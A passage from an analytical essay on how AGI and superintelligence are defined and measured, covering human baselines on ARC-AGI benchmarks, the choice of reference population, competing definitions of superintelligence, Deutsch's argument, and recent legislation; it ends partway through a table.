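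A system may also use one ability to make up for a weakness in another, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". Developers give models very long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so that a model with no long-term memory can reread what happened earlier. They also let models search for facts that the models can't reliably recall. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds create an illusion of generality. They argue that rereading everything is slow and expensive, and that it fails for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

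This is a good objection if the workaround does fail. But if a system's notes let it answer every question about last weekend's film and follow every instruction from last month, it is hard to see why it should lose marks for keeping its memories in a file. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and by that principle the notes would count.

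### Whether the tests measure the same thing in machines

Many mental tests rely on facts about people that may not hold for machines. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and those who can repeat more tend to reason better. A simple computer program can repeat a million digits without being able to reason. For reasons like this, Morris and colleagues say researchers must check whether a human test suits machines before using it in an AGI benchmark.

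A test can give a sign of an ability or take a sample of it. Quick reactions in a laboratory are a sign that somebody may drive well, whereas a drive through town is a sample of their driving. Signs that work for people may be worthless for machines, so samples are safer. Many of the tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues chose are samples. A system that can't recall an address from earlier in the day has a real weakness, whatever the cause.

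A model's success on a test is harder to interpret than its failure. The developer may have trained the model on the same or very similar questions, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword questions and try different ones of the same type. This can expose memorised answers, but a model that passes may still fail tasks that a person with the same score would find easy.

Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (here, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). It proposes testing each faculty by giving the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people the system outperforms.

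They report a profile rather than a total, so they don't have to average across faculties. But they still have to combine several tasks into one score for each faculty, which raises the same problem. In Fourati's calculations, GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing drops almost to 0 with a geometric mean because the model got no marks for rhythm, even though it recognised speech perfectly.

The framework has no scores for real systems yet, only profiles of three hypothetical ones. Many of the tests didn't exist when the framework was published. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, invited researchers to design tests for the five of the ten faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions (such as planning) and social cognition.

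Burnell and colleagues propose testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't reveal how the parts fit together and users never use the model on its own. They admit that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. It also makes it hard to test people and AI systems under the same conditions. An arithmetic test normally forbids calculators, but an AI system may have one built in. Giving people calculators too would make the comparison fairer, but the test would no longer measure arithmetic.

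## Whether the average human is a usable standard

Hendrycks, Morris, Burnell and their colleagues all compare machines with people, but they don't all use the same comparison group. Majumdar objects that "human-level intelligence" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in culture, upbringing, education and access to tools. He calls it a "sociological comparison" that can't define AGI.

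The objection is harder to answer as a dilemma:

1. To call a system human-level, we have to compare it with some person or group.
2. If we choose the average person, the standard is close to zero for every skill that most people never learn.
3. If we choose an expert in each field, nobody meets the standard.
4. A standard for human-level ability should not be close to zero on important skills, and at least some people should meet it.

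It follows that neither the average person nor the expert will do.

The second premise is clearly true of a skill like speaking Finnish. Fewer than one person in a thousand speaks the language, so a system that knew ten words would beat the median person and nearly everyone else. The median person has also never performed surgery, so a robot that could only stitch a small cut would be well above average.

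The third premise is true because training takes time. If it takes ten years to become an expert in a field, a person would need a century to master ten of them. If an AI reached "human level" by matching the median surgeon, judge, translator and so on across ten professions, half of surgeons would still be better than it at surgery, but nobody alive could match it across all ten.

### How many people are good at everything

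Few people are good at everything, even when the abilities don't require long training. Suppose we test people on ten abilities, and a person's score on one doesn't help predict the others. Half would be above the median on the first ability, a quarter on the first two, and 1 in 1,024 on all ten.

Spearman found that abilities tend to be positively correlated, so that figure is too low. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5 and the scores are jointly normal (each score, and any weighted sum of them, follows a bell curve), it rises to 1 in 11.

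This follows from treating each score as the sum of two parts. One part, S, is the same for all ten of a person's abilities, and the other is specific to one ability. These eleven parts are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on 0. A person is above the median on an ability if its specific part is greater than −S, and above the median on all ten if −S is smaller than all ten specific parts. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, −S follows the same curve as the specific parts, so each of the eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, and the chance that it is −S is 1 in 11.

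By the same reasoning, a person is as likely to be above the median on none of the ten abilities as on all ten, or on any number in between. The table compares this case with one in which the abilities are independent.

| What the person must achieve | Abilities independent | Every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median on at least eight of the ten | 1 in 18 | 3 in 11 |
| Above the median on all ten | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
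| In the top 10% on all ten | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 620 |
| In the top 1% on all ten | 1 in 100 billion billion | about 1 in 106,000 |

If ten abilities had correlations of 0.5 with one another, about 75,000 of the world's 8 billion people would be in the top 1% on all ten. The claim that nobody could match a composite of excellent people is therefore doubtful for abilities like these. It is much more plausible for trained skills, because time spent learning surgery leaves less time for learning Finnish.

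### The average man in the Air Force

A well-known study of body measurements illustrates the idea that the average person doesn't exist. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) looked for an average man among 4,063 of the US Air Force's flying personnel, using ten measurements that matter for clothing, such as height, sleeve length and waist. Daniels counted a man as average on one of them if his measurement fell within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a generous range that took in roughly the middle 25–30% of men on most measurements.

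Daniels went through the measurements one at a time. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of the 302 had an average sleeve length. As he continued, the number fell to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2. Neither of the last two men was average on the tenth measurement. Daniels then checked one of the two on 100 measurements and found that the man was in the middle 40% of the population on only 62.

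If the measurements had been independent, we would expect only about 6 men to remain after five steps, but 28 did. Body measurements are correlated, but not strongly enough for any of the men to be average on all ten.

Daniels was writing for designers. If a doorway is exactly as high as the average man, nearly half of all men will have to stoop, and clothes cut to ten average measurements may fit nobody well. But a standard for AI doesn't have to fit anyone. If the women in a country have 1.6 children on average, we can compare that number with another country's even though no woman has 1.6 children. Similarly, we can ask whether a system is above the human median on each of ten abilities even if no person is at the median on all of them.

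The study suggests that a system at the median on everything would be unlike almost any real person. Most people are noticeably better at some things than at others, so the system's performance would be a poor guide to a particular person's.

### Human scores on ARC-AGI-2

Human baselines come from particular people who took a test under particular conditions. The usual human score for ARC-AGI-2 is 60%, yet people are also said to be able to solve every task in it.

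The 60% dates from the test's launch in March 2025, when Johnivan (2025), in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, reported it as the human panel's average. Epoch AI gives the same average for over 400 participants. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people and report several different figures:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 62% | Successful attempts at all the candidate questions, many of which the designers later left out |
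| 66% | Successful attempts at questions after the designers had selected the tasks |
| 75% | Successful attempts after selection, with the results grouped by task |
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved |

None of these figures matches the 60% given at launch. The testing sessions ran until May 2025, so the launch figure may have come from an earlier part of the data.

An average score of 60% is compatible with people solving every task. If ten people try ten tasks and six people solve each one, the average score is 60%, but the group solves all ten tasks, even if no single person solves more than six. According to ARC Prize, about nine or ten people attempted each task, and only two of them had to solve it within two attempts. If a test contained only tasks that two people in ten could solve, the average human score would be 20%, even though humans had solved every task.

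Very hard tasks can also pass this check by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a task, a random group of ten has a 26% chance of including at least two who can.

The 100% is therefore also a composite, since it credits the group with tasks that different members solved. It is useful evidence that the tasks are not impossible or badly designed, but the average is a better standard for comparing one system with one person.

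### Human scores on ARC-AGI-3

For ARC-AGI-3, the two human figures are 100% and 48%. The 100% again means at least two people completed each game. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that about ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each and a limit of 30 minutes.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another.

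The 48% is instead the average tester's efficiency score, which gives partial credit to people who complete only some of the levels. OpenAI estimated it from logs of human play and published it beside its own model's results. The score for each completed level is the baseline number of actions divided by the player's number, squared, so someone who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels have more weight.

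The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. Suppose ten people try a game with one level. Five give up, and the other five finish in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 actions, so the baseline is 30. The three fastest players get 100%, the maximum for a whole game, and the other two get 56% and 25%. The five who finished average 76%, but all ten average only 38%, because those who gave up score zero and don't count toward the baseline.

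The forum commenter momom2 objected that the designers "cook their metrics to guarantee high human scores". This is partly fair, because humans score 100% by definition, not because a typical person does. But the designers published the definition, and a system that scores 100% has done roughly as well on every level as the typical person who completed that level. This is a demanding standard, since few people complete every game they try.

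The baseline was originally the second-best player's number of actions. ARC Prize changed it to the median because one lucky choice could determine the result on some levels. It also raised the maximum score for a level, and reports that the two changes together added only about half a percentage point to human and AI scores.

The 48% may underestimate what people can do. Participants received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, so abandoning a hard game for an easier one could earn them more. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, half the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. The designers excluded a few people who raced through the games, but others who gave up early might have succeeded if they had persisted.

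The estimate also covers only the public games, which are easier than the private ones that ARC Prize uses for official scores. The average tester would probably score below 48% on the private games, so we shouldn't compare that figure directly with Astra's official scores.

We can interpret a baseline properly only if the testers say how they produced it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had. If developers summarize the results with a figure that is neither a mean nor the measure they used for the model, they should justify that choice. This rule would be useful for ARC-AGI-3, where the choice between a median of successful players and a mean of everyone accounts for much of the gap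 between 100% and 48%.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many others appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

### Tools and the moving standard

People's performance also depends on their tools. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80–85.5% of 304 published medical cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The cases were unusually difficult, and the doctors were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the system is better than ordinary medical care, where doctors can look things up and refer patients to specialists.

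AI systems may also have tools that the people who set the human baseline lacked. In an extra experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs while it played the games. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of Astra and its tools.

If people may use tools, the human standard rises as the tools improve. This causes a particular problem when the tool is AI. Suppose an AI scores 80 on a test and a person working alone scores 60. If the person copies the AI's answers, they also score 80, and if they can correct a few of its mistakes, they score higher. A better AI would raise this person's score too. AI might then become much more capable without ever exceeding a person who used it well, so this standard would be a bad measure of AI progress.

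However, people don't always use AI well. Margondai and colleagues report that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. For example, a person may overrule the AI when it is right. Most of these experiments used older and simpler systems, so the results may not apply to current ones.

People's ability without tools can also change. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of experienced doctors looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics started using AI to help, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI afterwards. A system that found adenomas in 25% of procedures would have gone from worse than the doctors to better than them without improving.

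The study is weak evidence that using AI made the doctors less skilled, because only 19 doctors took part and the patients before and after the change were different. Other tools have sometimes had the opposite effect, as when calculators improved students' mathematical skills in classroom studies. Whatever AI's effect turns out to be, we can't assume unaided human ability will stay the same.

### Fixing the population and the year

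We can make the standard precise by stating the population, the year and the tools, such as adults in 2025 who have a pencil but no computer. This deals with Majumdar's objection that the reference point is undefined. "Taller than 90% of Norwegian men in 2025" is a sociological comparison, but it is clear. Fixing the year also keeps the standard from changing over time, just as economists use base-year prices to adjust for inflation.

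Defining the average human as the median adult in 2025 doesn't give a usable standard for every ability, because the median adult can't speak Finnish or perform surgery. But it works well for things that nearly every adult can do, such as following a conversation, finding the way home or noticing that a friend is upset.

For trained skills, we could use the median of the people who do the task, as Morris and colleagues do. The standard for surgery would then be the median surgeon. But this median can still depend on who gives up. Suppose 100 people take up the violin, one at each skill level from 1 to 100, and the weaker half stop playing. The median rises from about 50 to about 75, although nobody has improved. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline has a similar selection effect, because it leaves out people who fail to complete a level.

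Using the people who do each task also brings back the composite expert, since nobody matches the median professional in every profession.

### Choosing the baseline by purpose

The right baseline depends on why we are making the comparison. A firm deciding whether to use an AI system should compare it with the worker it would replace, rather than with the average person. Suppose a system detects 80% of skin cancers from photographs, while a dermatologist detects 90% and a family doctor detects 70%. The system would be a poor replacement for the dermatologist, but it could be an improvement for a clinic that has only a family doctor.

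Some tests already use specialists as the human baseline. OpenAI's GDPval compares models with professionals who have an average of 14 years' experience, on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Margondai and colleagues report that graders judged the best model of 2025 as good as or better than these professionals on just under half the tasks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, uses people with PhD-level expertise, who scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified themselves. Comparing models with an average adult would have been almost useless on either test, though a firm choosing between a system and a trainee might want a lower standard than 14 years' experience.

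The average person is sometimes the right standard even for a trained skill. A traveller who speaks no Finnish wants to know whether a translation program is better than nothing. The program may be far worse than a professional translator and still be very useful, so the right comparison is with the average person, who can translate almost no Finnish.

The composite expert can also be the right standard, even though no individual meets it. No one person could run the whole war economy that Gubrud had in mind, so his kind of AI should be compared with a workforce.

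The dilemma therefore fails at its fourth premise. A standard that is close to zero, or that nobody meets, is acceptable if it answers the question we are asking. We also don't need a real person who is average at everything.

"Human-level" is incomplete until we know which people the speaker means, and the choice can make an enormous difference. A system that is above the median adult in every field might be unable to do any skilled job, because the median adult can't do most skilled jobs, whereas a system that matches a specialist in every field could do nearly all of them. Showing that a system is human-level in the first sense therefore doesn't show that it can replace a workforce. If AGI requires the second, describing it as AI about as capable as a person is misleading.

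Whether the standard is average adults or experts makes no difference if a system is far outside the human range. A pocket calculator is better at long division than anyone. The choice matters while a system is passing through that range, which may not take long. Margondai and colleagues find that, where AI has overtaken experts, it has often gone from well below their level to matching or exceeding it in one or two years. In those fields, choosing experts instead of average adults may delay the date of "human-level" AI only slightly. The choice could matter much more for housework, since they report that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. If robots improve slowly, one that cleans as well as a careless teenager could arrive many years before one that cleans as well as a professional.

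## What makes an intelligence "super"

A superintelligence is supposed to be far above the human range, but definitions differ on which humans it must exceed and by how much, so a system can qualify under one definition but not another.

### How far above which humans

Good's 1965 definition described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. Bostrom's 1998 paper similarly required an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His 2014 book defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition doesn't mention the best brains, but Bostrom presumably still meant them, since a machine would need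 little surgical skill to exceed the median adult at surgery.

In a 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. He defined AI as at least as intelligent as the average human, and AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

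Chalmers's levels compare whole minds, which can give a different result from comparing them field by field. Suppose intelligence is the average score across ten fields, and the most intelligent person averages 80. A system that scores 85 in every field is an AI+. But if the leading specialist in each field scores 95, the system is worse than a specialist in every field, so it falls far short of Good's standard.

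The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to make "far above" measurable. Under its definition, an ASI must exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. For example, if the median chess professional is rated 2,500 and the best player 2,850, the gap is 350 points and an ASI needs a rating of 3,550. By the standard formula for chess ratings, it would score about 98% against the best player.

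This works for chess because the ratings have no upper limit. Suppose the median radiologist misreads 10% of scans and the best misreads 4%. The gap is 6 percentage points, and two more gaps of that size would put an ASI's error rate at −8%, which is impossible. We can avoid this by using ratios. The best radiologist makes 0.4 times as many mistakes as the median one, and two more steps of that size give an error rate of 0.64%. But then the standard depends on whether we measure the gap as a difference or a ratio. The problem is worse for Chalmers's mouse, because hardly any test gives informative scores for both a mouse and a physicist.

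| Definition | Which humans | How far above them |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | The best at each activity | Far |
| Chalmers's AI+ (2010) | The most intelligent person | Any amount |
| Chalmers's AI++ (2010) | The most intelligent person | As far as that person is above a mouse |
| Bostrom (2014) | Humans, without saying which | Greatly |
| AI Futures Project | The best at each task | Twice the gap between the best and the median professional |
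| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Better results in about a tenth of the time |

### Google DeepMind's two standards

In *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026, since revised), Genewein and colleagues set a low standard for AGI and a very high one for ASI. They define an AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are.

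An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, on virtually all tasks that interest people. It should also be faster, perhaps ten times or more. Compared with 20,000 experts, a system ten times faster would have about a year to do better than 200,000 person-years of work. Genewein and colleagues compare the size of such a group to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation.

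A large group isn't always better than one person. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. The definition allows for this by using the best result people could achieve, alone or in a group of the ideal size.

The experts have only the technology and culture of 2010, including its textbooks. Genewein and colleagues fixed the year so that better tools wouldn't keep raising the human standard. If the experts could use any technology, they could in theory build an ASI and give it the work, so no ASI could exceed human performance. Genewein and colleagues judge that experts starting from 2010 could not build one in ten years.

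The experts might still build narrower AI. Real researchers went from the technology of 2010 to the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 in about ten years. They relied on chips and methods that many other people developed during that decade, so the imagined group might not have managed it. But if the group could have done so, an ASI would need to produce something better than AlphaFold 2 in about a year.

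Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. They rejected it partly because it may be much harder to meet, since people using AI might go on improving its results long after it had overtaken the experts of 2010. Suppose a system makes one mistake in a thousand problems, the 2010 experts make a hundred, and people working with the system can find and correct its one mistake. The system is far better than the experts, but people are not yet obsolete.

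Their second reason is that the name is misleading. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to make things people find worthwhile, just as a perfect architect still needs to know what sort of house the client wants.

The definition they chose has problems too. Nobody can assemble the experts of 2010, so any comparison with them will involve guesswork. And some work can't go ten times faster. If a medical study has to follow patients for ten years, greater intelligence can't finish it in one. "Virtually all tasks" may be loose enough to exclude such cases, but it leaves unclear how many exceptions are too many.

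The breadth requirement is probably the hardest to meet. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI could outdo a whole research field on one problem like this and still be far from an ASI.

Their standards for AGI and ASI leave a wide gap between them. They say that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would fall in this gap, though it would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. A system slightly better than every individual human at everything would fall there too, although Morris and colleagues would already call it ASI.

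### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. One of his examples is a simulation of a human brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and do 27 years of thinking in a day. It would still have to wait for events in the outside world, so a week spent growing a bacterial culture would seem like about 190 years.

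A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times as many people as Earth. If one person in 10 billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, about 700,000 such people would be alive there at once. A collective is especially good at work that its members can divide, such as testing a million possible drugs, and has less of an advantage in writing a novel.

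A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Nobody can point to an example, so Bostrom relies on comparisons with animals. The writer Vernor Vinge made a similar point in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. The extra speed probably wouldn't be enough, and neither would having a million dogs.

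Only quality superintelligence suggests a difference in kind. The other two forms provide far more of the thinking that people already do. Most of the advantages that Genewein and colleagues expect digital minds to have are also differences in degree. Such minds can take in and process information faster, make exact copies of themselves and share what they have learned. A larger working memory (the information a mind can use at one time) is harder to classify, because it is a difference in degree that might let a mind understand things it otherwise could not.

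### Deutsch's case against superhuman understanding

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that no mind could understand things that people are inherently unable to understand. We can set out his argument as follows:

1. To understand something is to have a good explanation of it, and a mind can work through any explanation in a finite number of steps.
2. A universal computer can carry out any such series of steps, given enough time and memory.
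3. Human minds are universal too, and can also create new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses.
4. People can add to their time and memory with writing, computers and perhaps one day improvements to the brain.

It follows that machines can't have an explanation that we could never understand. They could surpass us in speed and memory, but they couldn't have a higher kind of intelligence.

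The third premise is the most doubtful. A person could carry out every step of a program without understanding what it was about. Searle's best-known example is a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. Deutsch therefore needs the claim about creating explanations as well as the claim about computation. But he admits that nobody yet knows how human creativity works, so it is hard to be sure that creativity has no limits.

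Deutsch also argues that if part of the world were inexplicable to us, it could affect the rest at any time, so we could not rely on our explanations of anything. He thinks believing in such a realm is no better than believing in the supernatural. This seems too strong. Sailors could predict the tides long before anyone had heard of general relativity. Similarly, there might be further laws that we will never grasp but that leave most of our present explanations as reliable as they are now.

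### Working memory, chimpanzees and time

People can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once. Suppose an explanation has twenty parts and every pair interacts. There are 190 pairs, and a person looking at four parts at a time sees six of them, so seeing every pair takes at least 32 looks. Someone with a notebook could manage that. But if the explanation depends on how all twenty parts interact at once, no set of four will show that interaction.

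The usual answer is that people combine many items into one. A strong chess player sees a king and the pawns sheltering it as a single pattern, and a mathematician can use a theorem in one line without recalling its fifty-page proof. Deutsch could say that people can break any real explanation into manageable pieces in this way. This has been true of the subjects we have understood so far, but any subject we couldn't break up would not be among them.

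The four-colour theorem is a partial example. Under this theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check nearly two thousand cases. Mathematicians understand why checking those cases is enough, but nobody has found a short reason why all of them work. A mind that could take in every case at once might see such a reason, if one exists.

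A small memory may even help a machine form abstractions. Genewein and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate only slowly. Machines that exchange information much faster might need such abstractions less and never learn to form them. In that case, a larger memory would let a machine store more facts without helping it explain them better.

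The comparison with chimpanzees raises a more serious objection to Deutsch's view. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same basic structure, yet no chimpanzee could understand eclipses, however long it was taught. If a fairly modest difference in brains lets humans understand so much more than chimpanzees, another difference of that size might let an intelligence understand much that humans cannot.

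Deutsch replies that there is a threshold, and that people have crossed it while chimpanzees have not. He compares this to systems for writing numbers. If M, for a thousand, is the largest Roman numeral, we need a thousand of them to write a million. A new symbol for a million would help only until we needed much larger numbers. We can write any whole number with our ten digits because the value of each digit depends on its position. An eleventh digit would make some numbers shorter but would not let us write any new ones.

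Ten digits are enough to write any whole number, so an eleventh would add no new ones. If human minds are like the ten digits, a smarter mind could not understand anything that is beyond us in principle. Comparing humans with chimpanzees can't show that our minds aren't like this. In Deutsch's favour, our brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, yet they turned out to be capable of quantum physics, which our ancestors never needed. But we can't infer much from not having found anything we are unable to understand, because we might not notice it, just as chimpanzees don't notice that they lack astronomy.

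Even if Deutsch is right about what is possible, it may not be feasible. Like the person working through a chess program with pencil and paper, someone might need far more than a lifetime to check every step of a long explanation. Thousands of people could divide up the work, but then none of them would have followed the whole explanation.

Deutsch could answer that people might one day add a machine's speed and memory to their brains. He would then be comparing machines with people who have any technology they could ever acquire, while Genewein and colleagues compare them with people who have 2010 technology. So an ASI by their definition could exist even if every premise of Deutsch's argument is true.

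His conclusion also leaves out an important way to be smarter, making better guesses. Suppose a proof requires 30 choices between two options, and a mathematician learns only at the end whether they were all right. Someone who gets each choice right 70% of the time will need about 44,000 attempts on average. Someone who is right 90% of the time will need about 24. Better judgement has the same effect here as thinking nearly 1,900 times as fast, without requiring more speed or memory.

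Deutsch's argument doesn't exclude a modest version of quality superintelligence. Such a machine would regularly find explanations that people would take centuries to find but might understand perfectly well afterwards. Its advantage over us would be one of degree, however large, like a great scientist's over an average one rather than ours over a chimpanzee.

### Superintelligence in official texts

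Philosophers can leave "greatly exceeds" vague, but legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to specify what the ban covers. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, a bill on evaluating the risks of advanced AI. According to an unofficial summary by Congress Docket, the bill's definition of artificial superintelligence includes both superhuman cognitive performance and the ability to operate autonomously for a long time. A system that outperformed humans but could only answer questions might therefore not meet the definition.

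Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, as well as any that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* adds that the system must surpass humans "across most fields". By contrast, MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* cites a summary of the bill that defines the covered systems as those able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or easily modified to do so.

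Because of the word "match", the median-level AGI of Genewein and colleagues would count as an illegal superintelligence. None of these accounts specifies which humans set the standard, so a court might have to choose between the average adult and the expert.

The part about destroying humanity concerns danger rather than general intelligence. It could cover a system that can design and release a deadly virus but do nothing else. That is sensible for a law meant to prevent a catastrophe. LawAI warns of "governance misspecification", which happens when a legal term meant to stand for a harm doesn't match that harm. Superhuman ability could be a poor proxy in this way, since a system might be better than people at most things without being especially dangerous. The drawback of defining ASI by its danger is that regulators would have to recognise the danger before the system did any harm.

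The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" in a different sense. The executive order of 29 September 2026, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law permits. For now, the term covers exactly the systems that an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. These include machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The systems do not have to outperform a person, so an ordinary spam filter would qualify. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

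The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the proposal was due by late November and need not be public, and changing the statute would require an act of Congress. The proposed definition has to reflect the capabilities that the order attributes to today's leading systems, such as amplifying human ingenuity. A system could amplify human ingenuity, as a good library does, without exceeding people at anything.

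Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day. Its commitments concern controls and audits for companies that train and deploy "frontier models". Neither Arnold & Porter nor IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord defines superintelligence. IANS quotes Trump's explanation of the name: "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest".

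Private companies may have to adopt the term as well. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make it mandatory. A binding rule would probably require a formal process and could face a free-speech challenge. Courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, as LawAI notes. If the new usage spreads, a future ban on "superintelligence" that didn't define the word might therefore appear to cover spam filters.

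## Whether AGI and superintelligence are points on one scale

Most definitions of superintelligence ask for more of what an AGI already has, such as better results on more tasks. This suggests that AGI and ASI are different amounts of one thing, as a hill and a mountain are different amounts of height. Genewein and colleagues argue for this view in three steps:

1. An agent's intelligence is its average performance across a very wide range of tasks, as in the Legg-Hutter score.
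2. This score is continuous, and can take any value up to that of AIXI, the theoretical maximum.
3. A system at the level of the median person would score far below one that outperforms large organisations of experts.

AGI and ASI are therefore two regions of one scale. Genewein and colleagues want to study how AI might get from one to the other, and they don't think this requires saying exactly where either begins. Similarly, a traveller can plan a journey from London to Edinburgh without knowing exactly where London ends.

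The distinction between AGI and superintelligence can be real even without an exact boundary between them. Childhood has no exact end, but a five-year-old and a forty-year-old differ in ways that matter to schools, employers and courts.

A continuous scale also doesn't show that AGI and ASI differ only in degree. Temperature is continuous, but we can skate on a pond at −10 °C and not at 10 °C. Something equally important might change between AGI and ASI.

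The first step of the argument is weaker than it looks. The Legg-Hutter score covers all computable tasks, while the definitions of AGI and ASI concern tasks that interest people. Genewein and colleagues say that they don't use the score literally, and that one could restrict it to tasks of human interest. But then someone has to decide how much each task counts. They also note that two agents with similar scores can have very different strengths.

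### When one score can rank two systems

We can always get a continuous score by weighting a system's results on different tasks and adding them up. But different weights may reverse the order of two systems, as they could for a pupil with even marks across subjects and one with uneven marks. The order stays the same under all positive weights only if one system is at least as good as the other at everything and better at something.

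Even among people, it is uncommon for one person to beat another at every ability. If ten abilities all correlate at 0.5, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people beats the other at all ten is 2 in 11. (The difference between their scores has one shared part and ten specific parts, so each person has a 1 in 11 chance of winning at all ten.) If the abilities were unrelated, the chance would be 1 in 512. So for most pairs of people, who ranks higher can depend on how the abilities are weighted.

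Current AI systems may be easier to rank. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the abilities of several systems on eight dimensions and finds that their profiles have broadly the same shape but different overall levels. For most systems, language and factual knowledge were among the strongest abilities, and planning actions and tracking objects were among the weakest. If the profiles had exactly the same shape, a system that scored higher than another on one dimension would score higher on all eight, so a single scale could rank them.

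Even then, human level would cover a long stretch of the scale rather than a single point, because people's strengths and weaknesses differ from those of AI systems. As AI systems improve, they pass people at knowledge of facts long before they pass them at keeping track of objects. Which part of that stretch counts as AGI depends on the definition.

### Five abilities that grow at different rates

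Suppose a series of AI systems improves steadily at five abilities. Each ability is scored so that 100 is the median adult's level and 200 is the level an ASI needs.

| Ability | Score in year 0 | Points gained each year | Year it reaches 100 | Score in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 80 | 20 | 1 | 280 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 20 | 2 | 260 |
| Programming | 40 | 20 | 3 | 240 |
| Vision | 40 | 10 | 6 | 140 |
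| Long-term memory | 20 | 8 | 10 | 100 |

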